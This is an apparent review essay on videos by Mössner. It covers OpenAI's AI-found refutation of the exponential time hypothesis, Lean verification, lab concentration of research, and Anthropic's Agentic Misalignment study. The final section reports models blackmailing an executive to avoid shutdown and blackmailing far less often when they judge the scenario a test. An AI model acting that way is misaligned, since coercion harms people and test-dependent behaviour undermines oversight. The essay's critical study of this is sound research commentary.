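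The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Xu (2026) explains it with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and at least one switch must be in its listed position. The goal is to determine whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can be translated into this form.

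With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The best earlier methods skip most of them and need only about 1.307ⁿ steps, but that is still exponential, so adding 26 switches means about a thousand times more work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some number c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every puzzle with n switches in time proportional to 2^(cn). If they are right, a better algorithm might lower the exponent, but the work would still grow exponentially.

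An algorithm that needed 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, because √n eventually drops below cn however small c is. (This is only an illustration, not the speed of OpenAI's algorithm.)

| Steps needed | 100 switches | 400 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (try everything) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 1.307ⁿ (best earlier methods) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 2^√n (would refute the hypothesis) | 1,024 | about 1 million |

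Even 2^√n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. P = NP would require an algorithm whose running time stays within such a power, so the hypothesis can be false while P and NP are still different. Popular AI makes this point. Xu calls the refutation an important step towards settling P versus NP, which seems generous, since it rules out only an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

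Fifteen minutes is a sensible length for all this. The video on TPMs defined them in about a minute, but a TPM is a component, and the hypothesis takes longer to explain because it is a claim about every possible algorithm. Viewers who don't see the difference between "slow" and "exponential" will get little out of the refutation.

### What falls with it

Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note published at TU Wien the next day, that OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists, and that it works for rules of any fixed length. It therefore also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which states that for long enough rules, no method does noticeably better than trying everything. Samoilova (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that Anthropic's model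 independently refuted the original hypothesis at about the same time.

Mössner gives the chapter "Was jetzt fällt" (what falls now) a little over five minutes. It should cover the many theorems computer scientists have proved of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then problem X has no fast algorithm". These theorems remain correct, but the hypothesis is false, so they are no longer a reason to think that X is hard. Szeider points out that this applies to every such theorem that relies on either hypothesis.

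A new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily make X easy. The usual proof translates 3-SAT into X, so a fast algorithm for X would also solve 3-SAT, but the proof doesn't show the reverse. Some problems can also be translated into 3-SAT. One is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that connected points always differ. Three true-or-false variables per point, one for each color, turn this into 3-SAT, so coloring gets a subexponential algorithm too. For measuring how many edits separate two long texts, the refutation only removes the main reason to believe that nobody could do much better than the textbook method.

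The new algorithm is slower than the old ones on any puzzle that fits into a computer. Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the version that attains the speed in the main theorem simply tries everything until the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). That number has 39,457 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

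This matters most for encryption. Encryption has not become easier to break, because of Szeider's threshold, but readers might conclude that it has from the summary of FAZ's *OpenAI-KI widerlegt Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which presents the hypothesis as a reason why at least some encryption would be extremely hard to break. The hypothesis also never guaranteed the security of any particular cipher, because it concerns the hardest puzzles of each size, while a cipher is secure only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find. Mössner, who specialized in cryptography, is well placed to explain this. His chapter is accurate if it distinguishes theorems that lose their support from encryption that is as strong as before.

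### Who does the work

In his last chapter, "Wer die Arbeit macht" (who does the work), Mössner asks a question that can be answered fairly well from the public record. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organize groups to understand the manuscripts. For this result it approached Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis and are now helping to explain why it is false.

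Xu reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release. A working group is to write a proof that people can read in full. An online review meeting is planned by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. The open letter *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invites other theoretical computer scientists to take part.

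A model found the proof, and academics are doing much of the work to make it intelligible. Unpaid reviewing is normal in science, and payment from OpenAI would have made their judgment less independent. But Mössner is right to raise the issue, because reviewers normally receive a paper that its authors have already made readable. Here the reviewers are doing much of that work themselves, while OpenAI could announce the result in October.

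### What Lean guarantees

For the second video, *Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* (the monopolization of research), Mössner ran "OpenAIs Lean-Beweis" (OpenAI's Lean proof) on his own computer. According to the description on s3nnet, the computer finished before he had finished the abstract. The description doesn't name the proof. The most likely candidate is the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, since he had covered it three weeks earlier and Popular AI confirms that its Lean version is public. But OpenAI had released a lot by then, and Bischoff writes of hundreds of AI proofs in *Schöne neue Mathematik-Welt*, a column for the German science magazine *Spektrum*.

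Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved, regardless of the author's reputation or the quality of the prose. If a language model hallucinates a step, Lean reports an error. This makes mathematics one of the few areas where people can accept a model's answer without trusting the model.

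Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The search may involve thousands of failed attempts, but the finished file contains only the steps that worked, and the kernel checks them once. So Mössner's story is plausible, even if he exaggerated a little for effect.

Anyone who repeats his experiment should also run Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any missing proof filled in with the placeholder `sorry`. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, with only a warning.

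A successful check guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a correct theorem. That is easy to notice, but a statement about algorithms depends on many definitions, and a mistake in one of them is harder to spot.

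Suppose the definition of an algorithm allowed a different program for each number of switches and ignored the program's length. There are only finitely many puzzles with 50 switches, so a program could store them all in a huge table with their answers and look up any answer quickly. Other programs could do the same for every other number of switches, so Lean would accept a proof that 3-SAT has fast algorithms. The proof would be correct but would have nothing to do with the exponential time hypothesis.

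Someone therefore has to read the definitions, and Szeider did. The Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though for a slower algorithm than the one in the paper's main theorem. That algorithm is still subexponential, so the hypothesis is false. The verified statement doesn't cover the exact speed given in the paper.

Mössner has a chapter titled "Wenn Maschinen selbst prüfen" (when machines do the checking) and then one titled "Wer prüft das alles?" (who checks all this?). That is the right order for explaining the difference between a proof and its statement, if that is the difference he means.

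### Using results without understanding them

Mössner also asks whether we are turning into "Haustiere" (pets) that use results they no longer understand. Nearly everyone already uses such results. Programmers, for example, encrypt data every day with methods whose mathematics they couldn't reconstruct. But until recently, somebody understood the method and could answer questions about it. When a model delivers a proof that even Impagliazzo finds unreadable, there may at first be nobody who can do that.

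Bischoff goes further and argues, too strongly, that AI proofs are worthless until people understand them. Researchers who know that the exponential time hypothesis is false can stop building on it without reading the proof. But Lean's check couldn't have shown them that the algorithm is useless below 2^131071 variables and clauses. Szeider had to study the construction to find that out, and anyone who wants to lower the threshold will need to understand it even better. This is a good argument for the planned human-readable proof, and a better reply to the pet comparison than saying that the computer has checked everything.

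### Is research becoming a monopoly?

The title of the December video is an accusation, but neither the description nor the four chapter titles contains Mössner's argument for it. Others have made the case. *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and announced it in a tweet during the World Cup final. Alpöge works at Anthropic and has access to its most advanced models and tools. A university mathematician may have to wait months for a comparable model to go on sale.

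Trust is also a problem when researchers have to use a competitor's tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The announcement raised questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. Axios also raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on discoveries they haven't published. If they can't, they have to choose between working more slowly and possibly helping a rival.

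In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI says that the benefits of frontier AI should not be concentrated in a few companies, and it offers 100,000 researchers free access. It received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places and decided to fill the first 10,000 by lottery. In November it raised the overall target to 200,000, according to its *Science* page. The offer is serious, but OpenAI still decides who gets access and which models they can use. The offer also does little about the gap between those models and the ones OpenAI's own staff use.

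The better reply to Mössner's title is that two competing companies refuted the same hypothesis at almost the same time, which doesn't fit a monopoly. The results are also public, and Mössner checked one at home without OpenAI's permission or hardware. Although the ability to check proofs has spread widely, finding them has become concentrated in a few companies. "Monopolisierung" overstates this concentration, but by less than OpenAI's access program might suggest.

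### The graphics card that blackmails Kyle

Mössner probably made a third video, but its only explicit credit is to Linux Guides, so this report doesn't use it as evidence of his views. Spaan's *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?* (is there anything to the AI panic?) gives that credit but embeds the video from Mössner's PeerTube server. The server is weak evidence that he made it, because Spaan embeds the December video, which the blog credits to The Morpheus, from a different provider. The third video's first chapter, "Meine Grafikkarte erpresst Kyle" (my graphics card blackmails Kyle), would fit Mössner, who had made a video about local models in August.

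Kyle's name almost certainly comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave language models control of a fictional company's email account. A model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The chapter title suggests a repeat of the test with a model running at home, but doesn't specify the model, its instructions or how many attempts it took.

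A model that blackmails Kyle in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. A single successful demonstration therefore shows that the model can produce a blackmail threat in this situation, but not that it usually does. Anthropic also made the situation artificial by deliberately putting the threat of shutdown next to the compromising information and leaving the model few alternatives, so even 96% is not an estimate of how often an office assistant will blackmail someone.

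The experiment is artificial, but it can still be useful, as crash tests are. An invented scenario can reveal which conditions bring out a behavior if someone changes them one at a time, for example by removing the affair, canceling the shutdown, or giving the model another way to object. A home setup is good for this because the downloaded parameters stay the same and other people can repeat the test on an identical model.

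Models may also notice that the scenario is invented. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model that behaves well in an obviously staged office might therefore behave worse in a real one. The video's third chapter, "Was draußen schon wirklich passiert ist" (what has really happened out there), covers actual incidents, which are better evidence of what models do outside tests, although nobody controls the conditions.
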